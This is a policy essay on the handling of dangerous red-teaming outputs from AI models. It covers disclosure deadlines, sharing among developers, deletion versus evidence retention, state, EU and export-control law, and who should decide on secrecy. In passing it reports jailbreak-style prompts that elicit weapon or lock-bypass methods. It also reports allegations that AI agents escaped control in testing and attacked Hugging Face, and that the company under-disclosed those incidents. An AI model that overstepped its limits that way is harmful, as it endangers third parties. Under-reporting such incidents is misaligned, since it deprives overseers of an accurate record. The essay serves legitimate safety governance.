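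Software companies handle secrets of this kind through a well-established practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker gets a fixed period to repair it, and the finder then publishes. The deadline gives the maker more reason to hurry, because the flaw will not stay secret. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days.

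AI strains this system by finding flaws faster than people can fix them. When OpenAI published its policy for flaws it finds in other organizations' software in June 2025, it deliberately set no standard deadline, partly because it expected AI to find more flaws and more complicated ones. Google took a different approach the next month, when Project Zero began a trial of publicly naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. The trial includes Google's AI flaw-finder, Big Sleep. People who depend on the product learn from the announcement that a fix is coming. Attackers also learn which product to search, though finding the flaw in a large product can still take a lot of work.

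Both approaches assume that a fix will eventually make the withheld information harmless. This is roughly true of software, though an unpatched computer stays vulnerable and attackers can study a patch to work out what it repaired. It is also true of many things an automated red team finds. If the engineer changes her chatbot so that it no longer tells strangers how to open a parcel locker, the prompts that fooled it lose most of their value. But the method the chatbot described may still work, so it is worth keeping secret until somebody changes the locks.

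Nobody can remove people's vulnerability to a nerve agent the way they can replace a faulty lock. A treatment or better protective equipment would reduce the danger, as people hoped with the botulinum toxin, but these take years and may never reach everyone. A disclosure deadline makes no sense for a nerve agent design, because nobody is working on a fix that the deadline could speed up, and no fix would be ready by then.

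The Paraphrase Project falls between these cases, which helps to explain why it needed both a patch and a custodian. The patch closed most of one route to a dangerous protein, so the researchers could safely disclose that the route had existed. But the patch did not change the proteins themselves. If one of the redesigned toxins works, it will still work for anybody who can get the DNA made without screening, and US law does not yet require every supplier to screen.

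Red teams could therefore ask what system weakness each restricted output reveals, and whether the output would still be dangerous if that weakness were fixed. A team can publish the weakness on a deadline and keep under controlled access any content that would still be dangerous after a fix. A single log entry often contains both. For example, a prompt that gets a model to describe a weapon reveals a flaw in the model, and the description remains dangerous even after the flaw is fixed.

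Open-weight models make it harder to decide when to publish an attack. Feffer and colleagues plan to notify the developers of the five open-weight models they attacked. Those developers can improve the next version, but they cannot change the copies people have already downloaded, so any attack that works on those copies will keep working. A researcher who waited for the flaw to disappear would never publish. It seems better to give the developer a fixed period to warn users and prepare a safer version, and then publish the attack without the dangerous answers it produced.

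### Sharing among developers

An attack that works on one company's model may well work on another's, so a developer that keeps its findings private leaves its competitors' users exposed. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Little is public about how much they have exchanged since, which makes the agreement hard to judge. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but the Forum could publish how many warnings members shared and how quickly they acted on them, without describing the warnings themselves.

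DNA suppliers offer some reason for optimism. Diggans pointed out that their consortium includes fierce competitors who have worked together on screening since 2010. The updated software was also available by the time the Paraphrase team told the whole consortium about the problem, so a leak would have done less harm. But an AI company that finds a general way around safety training may have no fix to share with its warning.

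A developer that discovers an attack can choose how much to share. Another developer usually needs the prompt to test its own model, but not the dangerous answer. If even the prompt is too sensitive, the finder could offer to run the test itself or send a filter that recognizes the attack, much as the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave Anthropic warning signs rather than weapons secrets. The recipient learns less from these alternatives. A company that receives only a filter, for example, can block the attacks the filter was built for but may not learn why its model was vulnerable.

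Membership is a harder problem, because a small developer or foreign laboratory that releases open weights may be outside the Forum and need the warning just as much as members do. Beal's rule helps a little, since a laboratory that could easily find the same flaw gains little from hearing about it. But some outsiders will be rivals that members would rather not help, and a company might call a secret dangerous when its value is mainly commercial. An intermediary that has no model of its own to sell, like IBBIS in biology, would be better placed to decide who gets the warning.

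Alexanian wants AI developers to have a regular way, before a paper comes out, of telling the people who must respond. Diggans would like the Paraphrase tests repeated every six months, because the design tools used in the project were already two years old when it was published. Repeating the tests would show whether the patches still worked, but it would also add a new set of dangerous designs to the archive twice a year, and IBBIS would have to guard each set for as long as it stayed dangerous.

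## Destroying outputs or keeping them as evidence

Destroying a dangerous file is the surest way to stop thieves from copying it. But a company that destroys its red-teaming outputs also destroys the record of what its model did, which auditors, regulators and courts may later want. Deleting raw outputs that a thief could easily generate again adds little safety, and the lost evidence can matter more. Deletion is much more useful for the few outputs that experts have selected and checked, once defenders have finished with them.

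### What deletion removes

Deleting outputs prevents their theft but doesn't remove the knowledge of how to make them, as Ekins and his co-authors recognized about their toxic molecules. Anyone with the same model, prompts and settings can repeat a run.

Deleting raw outputs can destroy evidence while leaving most of the danger, because an attacker may be able to run the same prompts again. The new text will usually differ from the original, since models choose their words partly at random, but any working method would be enough for the attacker. An investigator who wants to know what a company saw needs the original outputs.

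Selected outputs are different because selecting them takes a lot of work. In the invented run of 100,000 outputs, a thief who stole the final folder of 95 would avoid more than 500 hours of reviewing. If the company had deleted the folder, the thief would have to run the model again and find an expert to sort the results. Laboratory confirmation would take even more work to repeat.

An engineer short of disk space would naturally do the opposite, deleting the bulky raw log and keeping the short list of things that worked. That is reasonable while someone is still fixing the weaknesses, but afterwards the list is the part she should most want to destroy.

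She also has to find every copy, including any in the cloud provider's backups or the logs of an outside company that graded the answers. If developers trained a model on the outputs, deleting the files won't remove what the model learned.

If the company encrypts the outputs as soon as software creates them, it can later destroy the key and make every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. Destroying the key doesn't affect copies that somebody decrypted and saved elsewhere. Encryption also has to start before anyone has judged the outputs, which is a practical reason to apply at least light restrictions from creation.

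### When to stop keeping a file

A simple rule is to keep an output for another year if

V > p × H

where V is the expected defensive value of keeping it for that year, p is the chance of a leak during the year, and H is the harm a leak would add. H should exclude harm that attackers could cause anyway, so it is small for anything they could easily regenerate.

Suppose the engineer with the parcel lockers has three replies that describe working ways to open a locker. Using them to test new versions of the chatbot is worth $5,000 this year. A leak has a 1% chance of happening and would lead to $200,000 of extra thefts, so the expected harm is $2,000. That is less than the replies are worth, so she should keep them. By next year she has built a good automatic test, and the replies are worth only $500 to her. If the expected harm is still $2,000, she should delete them. If the company has changed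 the locks by then, a leak would do almost no harm and she could safely keep them.

The rule gives much vaguer answers about mass harm. Suppose a stolen design could lead to 10,000 deaths, and the chance that a thief could and would use it successfully is between one in ten and one in 10,000. With a 1% annual chance of a leak, the expected number of deaths per year is between 10 and 0.01. That range is too wide to settle most arguments, but it does suggest that the company should find out who could use the design before debating the quality of its security.

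A yearly figure can also make long storage look safer than it is. If the chance of a leak is p each year, the chance of at least one leak in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% a year, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is about 9.6%. The last column of the table covers the case where three organizations each hold a copy and each has its own 1% annual chance of a leak.

| Years kept | One copy | Three copies |
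| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26.0% |

If every copy of a file carried the same constant, independent yearly risk, three copies kept for ten years would be as risky as one copy kept for thirty. These numbers are invented, and real risks are neither constant nor fully independent. The yearly risk may well be rising as AI agents get better at breaking into computers, while the defensive value of most files falls as developers fix the weaknesses the files reveal.

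V leaves out a file's value as evidence, which the company is badly placed to estimate. The output that would most embarrass it in court may also be the one it can most easily describe as too dangerous to keep. The nuclear rules forbid officials to classify information to hide embarrassment. A ban on deleting files for that reason would be at least as useful, because deletion, unlike classification, can't be reversed. Setting the deletion date before the run helps, because nobody knows yet which outputs will look bad.

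### What the AI laws require

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to report on catastrophic risks, but none of these laws requires developers to publish or hand over raw test outputs. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is already in force. The New York State Senate (2026) bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act uses much of the same wording and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds yearly audits from 2028. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, set out in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), does cover some raw outputs.

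| Rules | What the developer must provide | How long it must keep records | What it may leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Published summaries of its risk assessments and their results | 5 years for information it redacts | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | The same |
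| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus access for an independent auditor | 5 years for redacted information; the audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years | The same from published documents, but the auditor sees unredacted versions |
| EU code of practice | A report to regulators with evaluation results and samples of inputs and outputs | At least 10 years for descriptions of evaluations; at least 5 for incident records | Only what national security law requires, though the published summary can omit sensitive parts |

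In all three states, companies must summarize their risk assessments only if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The parcel-locker company is well outside that group, and so are most contractors who do red-teaming for others.

The states' five-year rule covers only information that a developer redacts from a published document. If a company includes a model's answer about toxins in its report and then blacks it out, it must keep the answer for five years, but this rule doesn't require it to keep answers that the report mentions without including. A careful company will therefore leave the answers out of the draft, which is good for security but leaves less for an investigator to find.

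The three laws do give companies an indirect reason to keep more. Each forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that reported reassuring test results and then deleted the tests would struggle to show that its report was reasonable. The laws also exclude risks from information already public in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A company that relies on this exclusion could record the public source, which is usually safer than keeping the model's answer.

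The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, would have required developers to document and keep detailed test results, according to *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a note by the American law firm Skadden. The governor had already negotiated changes with lawmakers, and the resulting amendment repealed the earlier text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, dates the amendment's signing to March 27, 2026. The amendment also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator consider further reporting requirements, so a duty to keep test results could return as a regulation.

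Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois's audits as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, which includes checking whether the developer has made misleading statements about risk. An auditor probably could not check a summary of dangerous outputs without reading some of them. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes, copies or the removal of any material, so an outsider can check the evidence without creating another copy that could be stolen. However, the Act does not expressly forbid a developer from deleting the outputs before the auditor arrives, a gap the state could easily close.

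The EU code is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to sign it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the EU's AI Act. The code, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a signatory's report to the EU's AI Office to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any record of a model's behaviour that materially helps in understanding a risk. The AI Office can ask for more random samples later.

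In the invented run, where one output in a thousand is hazardous, five random samples would have about a 0.5% chance of including a hazardous one. If the AI Office asked for 1,000 random samples, the chance would be about 63%. A hazardous output is more likely to reach the AI Office through the duty to include especially informative records, because a red team's most informative record may well be its most dangerous.

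The developer can't black out the dangerous part unless a national security law requires it to. An American company could presumably withhold an answer containing Restricted Data, but usually not a dangerous answer about a virus, because US law doesn't treat biological information the same way. The AI Office can specify a secure channel for the report, but it must then guard its own copy.

The ten-year rule requires a detailed description of each evaluation and its results, which a company can write without including the dangerous answers. The code sets no separate period for the raw outputs, even though a company that has deleted them can't supply further samples. Before deleting anything, a signatory would be wise to ask the AI Office whether it wants more samples. If the risk of a leak is 1% a year, keeping the whole archive for ten years just in case would carry nearly a one-in-ten chance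 of a leak.

### When a company has to stop deleting

In American courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone sues. From then on, a deletion schedule that was lawful can become unlawful. Lawyers call the instruction to stop deleting a litigation hold. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case against a bank, a federal judge ruled in 2003 that the duty to preserve covers all relevant documents but not multiple identical copies. A red team under a hold can therefore usually move the outputs to a safer place and delete the duplicates, as long as one complete copy survives.

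Under the federal rules, a judge can order remedies if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records and nobody can restore or replace them. New outputs from the same prompts would be a weak replacement, for the same reason that the investigator needs the March outputs. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or even decide the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

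A court can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the case. The duty to save newly deleted chats ended that September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. A similar order could prevent a company from destroying its dangerous outputs by the date it had promised the public.

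The investigations of 2026 are much closer to red-teaming. On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays a statement by a person familiar with the investigation that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents and safeguards. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives less than two weeks later. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organizations. A contractor that tests models for a large developer should therefore not assume that only its client has to keep records.

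California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July incident in which the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of any improper gains, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of its unfair competition law. OpenAI's duty to preserve records probably began well before the lawsuit, because a company whose software has broken into another company can expect legal trouble, and California had served an investigative subpoena on September 30. A red team that waited for the lawsuit before suspending its deletion schedule could have erased four months of evidence.

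The case also shows why old test logs can matter. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, while publicly disclosing only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", and what OpenAI could foresee depends partly on what its earlier tests had shown. OpenAI replied that the suit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If some of the incidents were trivial, the logs could also help OpenAI, because they would be the best way to prove it.

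### Dangerous evidence in court

A file can be kept as evidence without being published. A judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see it and what they may do with it. In the copyright case, the court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats, relying on a protective order and the removal of details that identified users. Removing those details works well for privacy, but it would not make a weapon design less dangerous, because the danger is in the content itself.

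Stricter terms would suit dangerous outputs better. The judge could allow only named experts to read them, on a computer without an internet connection, much as Illinois lets developers restrict auditors. The two sides could agree on a description, such as "the model gave a mostly correct method in 12 of 50 attempts", so nobody would need to read the method. They could also choose a random sample, but that would work badly if the case depended on one unusual output.

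A protective order depends on people obeying it and keeping their computers secure. If both sides' experts receive copies, the risk moves towards the last column of the leak table. Secrecy also impedes justice. In the *Progressive* case, the magazine's lawyers could not tell their own clients what the argument was about. Having experts read the outputs on the company's premises avoids the extra copies but leaves the company in control of the only one. A neutral custodian would be better for evidence that could decide a case.

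### Keeping less than everything

Most disputes about a test will be about how many dangerous answers a model gave, how serious they were and what the company did about them. A summary can cover all of this without reproducing the answers. It is easy to keep and fairly safe if the writer avoids explaining why something would work. But because the company wrote it, it is weak evidence once the outputs are gone. The company could have an outsider compare the summary with a random sample of the outputs before deleting them.

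A hash makes later tampering easier to detect. It is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter in the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically work out a long file from its hash. If the company lodges the hashes with an outsider on the day of a run, it can't later swap an embarrassing output for a harmless one without the change showing. (For short or predictable outputs, somebody could guess the text and check the guess against the hash, so the company should mix in a secret random value first.)

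But a hash can't replace a deleted file, because it only shows whether another file matches the original. In principle, a company that had fixed the random settings could delete the outputs, repeat the run for a court and use the hashes to prove that the text was identical. In practice, small differences in hardware or software can change a model's answer, and one changed word would make the hashes differ. The company would also have to keep the model, prompts and settings, which are everything a thief would need to recreate the outputs.

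Sealed deposit is better for the few outputs that are both dangerous and important as evidence. The company encrypts them and gives the file to one organization and the key to another, so a thief would have to steal from both. If each had a 1% chance of a leak in a given year and the leaks were independent, the chance of both leaking that year would be 0.01%. The two holders would release the material only on agreed conditions, such as a court order. Unlike the IBBIS scheme, which is meant to let scientists use the data, a sealed deposit normally stays closed, so it needs no committee to judge applicants. Someone does need to check occasionally that the file still exists and the key still works.

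The company can delete everything else by a set date, in front of a witness. An outside auditor would be a good choice, since an employee may find it hard to refuse a manager who wants something deleted. The record should state how many files the company deleted, their hashes, the rule that set the date, and when the last backup will expire. Before the company erases anything, the witness should ask whether an audit is unfinished and whether the lawyers have issued a hold, because a judge may not accept a deletion schedule as an excuse for destroying evidence.

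## Who has the authority to decide

If an American company's own test produces a workable design for a dangerous virus, no federal official has a general power to make the company keep the design secret. Officials can demand copies and restrict exports, and prosecutors can act if somebody knowingly gives the design to an attacker. Otherwise the company decides who may read the file. British law is stricter about dangerous documents, but testers mostly find out only afterwards whether their reason for holding one was good enough.

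### Why officials can't simply classify the file

Executive Order 13526, which covers ordinary government secrets, lists weapons of mass destruction among the subjects that officials may classify, but it requires a government connection, which a purely private test lacks. If the company shows officials its virus design, they can classify their own written assessment of it, but not the company's original.

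Suppose a twelve-person start-up in Boston with no government money tests a biology model one night and finds such a design the next morning.

| Authority | What it could compel | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FBI and federal prosecutors | Seizure of the file, with a warrant | They need good reason to think it is evidence of a crime |
| Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general | Copies of records, by subpoena | A subpoena does not make the company keep its own copy secret |
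| Congressional committee | Documents and testimony | The same, and the committee may publish what it receives |
| Commerce Department | A licence before the company shares the file with foreigners | It has little hold over sharing among Americans |
| The government's AI testing center | Nothing without the company's agreement | It has no power of its own to demand a model or its outputs |

Federal law also makes it a crime to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction intending that they be used for violence, or to give them to someone the sender knows is planning violence. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The law covers a malicious insider, but not an engineer who leaves the file on an open shared drive or posts it to warn the public.

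The government required more under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to make developers of the largest models report their red-teaming results. Even that order did not require companies to secure the results. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

If the Defense Department had paid the start-up to run the same test, the start-up would have produced the design for the government, and an official could have classified it. Staff on classified contracts also sign secrecy agreements, which American courts enforce firmly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his profits from a book he had published without the review he had promised to seek, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified. The editors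 of *The Progressive* had made no such promise, so the government had to overcome the strong presumption against prior restraint.

### Testing agreements

A testing agreement is looser than a contract for secret work. The main government tester in the United States is a small Commerce Department center that until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the center's parent institute, NIST, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have joined the companies that let the center test their models before release. The older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memorandums, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

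By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Government evaluators are therefore likely to generate some of the most dangerous outputs, which the government can classify because it produced them. But if a company's own testers later get one of the same outputs, such as a virus design, from the same model, the government did not produce that copy, and the company can handle it as it likes unless its agreement restricts this.

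A good agreement would settle in advance who owns the outputs and what happens when both sides find the same thing. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these agreements do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

The center is also struggling. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White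 House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

That counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, has more money but no more legal power. It is part of the government's science and technology department and tests models that companies choose to share. The British government's 2025 memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI are also voluntary. If a developer stopped cooperating, the institute could not order it to hand over a model or a log.

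President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a larger role in June 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that its testing section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

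The order is about models and hacking, so it gives nobody authority over the start-up's virus design. It could still affect how companies handle outputs. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions, including about their red-teaming results, and warns that hackers could target the sensitive details that build up in federal systems. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, which makes it hard for a small company that hasn't seen the terms to volunteer.

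### Four laws that do restrict private material

Governments already restrict some material that private individuals create. The four laws below differ most in whether someone must look at the material before the restriction begins.

| Law | When control begins | Who decides | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention Secrecy Act (US) | When an order arrives, after a patent application | A defence agency, acting through the Commissioner of Patents | To the agency, then the Secretary of Commerce |
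| Export controls on technical data (US) | When information fits a published description, or when a company receives an individual letter | The exporter at first, then the Commerce or State Department | Mainly inside the department, though courts can hear constitutional claims |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 (UK) | When somebody knowingly makes, holds or views the record | Police and prosecutors, then a jury | Ordinary criminal appeal |
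| Laws on child sexual abuse imagery (US and UK) | At creation | Legislators in advance; in the UK scheme, ministers authorize testers | Criminal appeal, or judicial review if ministers refuse |

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials stop inventors, even those who have never worked for the government, from disclosing their inventions. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency head concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order secrecy. An order lasts for up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed any number of times. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and be imprisoned for up to two years. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, most of them renewals, since the government typically issues only around a hundred new ones a year.

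The inventor can claim compensation for the damage and sue if the agency offers too little. Most proposals for restricting AI outputs would give a red team less than this, although an inventor's loss is hard to prove when nobody was allowed to sell the invention. The Act would seldom cover threat scenarios, because it applies only when someone has filed a patent application, and few people would try to patent a weapon they had produced in a test.

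A secrecy order can come too late. In 1986 three researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, applied for an American patent on a zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove that you know a secret without revealing it. Early in 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the US Army's request. The researchers had already lectured on the work, so the order required them to warn people who knew about it. The government soon withdrew the order, and mathematicians generally credit the NSA with arranging this. An inventor without such support would have had to start by petitioning the agency that wanted the secrecy.

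Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act covers conduct much closer to what a red team does. It is an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, and since 2019 to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person sympathized with terrorism. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, narrowed the offence to material that by its nature would give practical help, and required that the defendant knew what kind of information it was. An unread log is therefore probably outside section 58 until a tester opens the flagged answers.

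A person with a "reasonable excuse" is not guilty, and the Act gives journalism and academic research as examples. Once the defendant has produced some evidence of an excuse, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent before the case can be brought. A commercial red team would have a good argument because the list of excuses is open-ended, but nobody can approve the excuse in advance. A large company can take legal advice and accept that uncertainty, whereas a student who tests models at home might reasonably give up.

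Outside the nuclear field, laws on child sexual abuse imagery come closest to treating material as hazardous from the moment of creation. In Britain, making such an image is a crime whatever the purpose, apart from narrow exceptions such as investigating crime, and a tester who gets one from an image model has made it. American federal law also bans creating or possessing realistic images of this kind and has no general exception for safety testing. Developers in both countries have therefore had to test indirectly, which can miss failures that a direct test would reveal.

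In November 2025 the British government proposed a remedy in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers would authorize selected AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce the illegal images. The government also promised to have experts design safeguards against leaks and look after the testers' wellbeing. Ministers had decided that the strictest rule in this area was hindering safety work, so they proposed an exception that would keep the rule just as strict for everyone else.

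This is a useful precedent for authorized testers, but a weaker one for restriction at creation. An abuse image is usually recognizable on sight, does harm whether or not it is accurate, and has no legitimate use for the public, none of which is reliably true of a paragraph about a virus.

### Export controls, and a model that went offline for 18 days

American export controls apply to information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's lists include technology for producing certain pathogens, toxins and chemicals, whether a person or a machine wrote the text. The exporter has to work out whether a file fits the description. As with Restricted Data, the controls apply even if no official has marked the file. According to Lawfare, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If the start-up's chief biologist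 is Canadian, the company may need a licence to show her its own log. That depends on the item, since Commerce is more lenient towards close allies.

Commerce generally stops controlling technology once it is published, and with a few exceptions nobody needs Commerce's permission to publish. This leaves a gap in the rules, because the start-up might need a licence to email its design to one colleague in Brazil but not to post it publicly. The Dutch government took a stricter view of European rules when it required a licence for a manuscript on bird flu.

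Guns are one exception. In 2013 the State Department ordered a Texas company, Defense Distributed, to take down files for a 3D-printable pistol, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. The company sued on free-speech grounds, and the government settled in 2018 without a final ruling on the main question. The Commerce Department has since required licences for posting ready-to-print gun files. Designating a category in advance like this works better than ordering a takedown after the files have spread.

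The government used export law much more aggressively on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the usual public consultation. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by the American law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic needed a licence before it could share its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models with any foreign national, including those it employed, and had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic took both models offline. The department withdrew the controls 18 days later.

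Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that, according to Anthropic, officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. If so, the government restricted two models because of answers they might give. This is about as close as the government has come to restricting AI outputs before anyone has judged them, and the restriction also covered every harmless answer.

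The order's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, identifies two grounds in the letter: a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on military intelligence. The Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered all foreigners. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The blog suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for widely available software, but that argument is uncertain because the public could use Claude but not download a copy.

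The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, quotes two lawyers who think that export rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" and fit poorly with models that answer strangers on demand. The lawyers are probably right about live models, but a red-teaming log is static information, and sending it to a colleague is a discrete transfer. Export law therefore suits stored test records better than it suits the model Commerce applied it to.

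The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, says the directive amounts to the mandatory preclearance that Trump's June order disclaimed, and objects that Commerce had published no criteria. The order and the directive can legally coexist, because the order says only that its own section does not authorize preclearance and leaves other statutory powers alone. The objection about criteria is stronger. Fortune (2026) reports that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with US interests, which is not a standard another developer can test its own model against.

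Anthropic could have appealed inside the Commerce Department. Congress has exempted these decisions from most ordinary court review, so a lawsuit would probably have had to raise a constitutional question or argue that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers. Either would have taken longer than 18 days.

### Comparing the people who could decide

| Decider | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Accountability | Reach across borders |
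| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Knows the model, often not the subject | Minutes | Poor | Poor unless outsiders can check | Wherever it has staff |
| Funder | Can hire experts | Weeks, and best before the work starts | Fair | Good for public bodies | Follows its money |
| Journal | Good, through reviewers | Weeks or months | Fair | Limited | Wide, but only for papers it receives |
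| Independent custodian | Good in its own field | Days or weeks | Good if its funding is secure | Depends on its rules | By contract, in many countries |
| Government agency | Good, including secret knowledge | Hours to months | Exposed to politics | Good if it has to give reasons | Its own territory, plus exports |
| Court | Borrowed from witnesses | Days to years | Best | Published reasons and appeals | Its own jurisdiction |

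The developer has to make the first decision, because nobody else knows that the scenario exists. It makes sense to limit the developer's role to restricting access to anything suspicious for a few days and telling somebody. Someone who knows the subject and has nothing to gain from the outcome should then decide whether the restriction continues.

An independent custodian seems the best candidate for that second decision. IBBIS, the Geneva organization that guards the Paraphrase Project's data, already makes similar judgements about proteins. It can also treat a researcher in Brazil or Japan the same as an American one, which a US agency can't easily do. But a custodian can enforce only what people have agreed to, so it couldn't stop the start-up from posting its design online.

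Only the state can handle that case. An agency can act quickly and may know why an innocent-looking file is dangerous. The Fable letter shows both that speed and what can go wrong when an agency doesn't have to explain itself. The NSA's new role has a similar weakness. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch errors. She proposes that research centers such as MITRE, which work under long-term government contracts, assess the models before cleared agencies decide. These centers depend on the government's money rather than developers', so they would be better at catching an honest technical mistake than at resisting political pressure.

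Courts are slow and know little biology, but they are the only body on the list that can overrule an agency. The judge in the *Progressive* case had no independent technical advice. The court that oversees American intelligence surveillance offers a partial model for providing it. Its judges routinely handle secret material, and since 2015 they have been able to call on outside advisers with security clearances, including technical ones. A similar panel could review a restriction within days without publishing the output.

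Funders and journals matter less here, because a company that pays for its own tests and doesn't submit a paper will never meet either.

These bodies have little authority abroad. If a model with openly available weights can produce the virus design, an American order covers only the American copy, and a laboratory elsewhere can generate its own. An agreement among governments on a few named subjects would help, but someone would still have to find the files it covers.

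### When secrecy protects the company

Whoever decides what counts as sensitive can also punish people for sharing it. If the developer decides, it can use the same rule to restrict both weapon designs that endanger the public and information that would embarrass the developer.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News/Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

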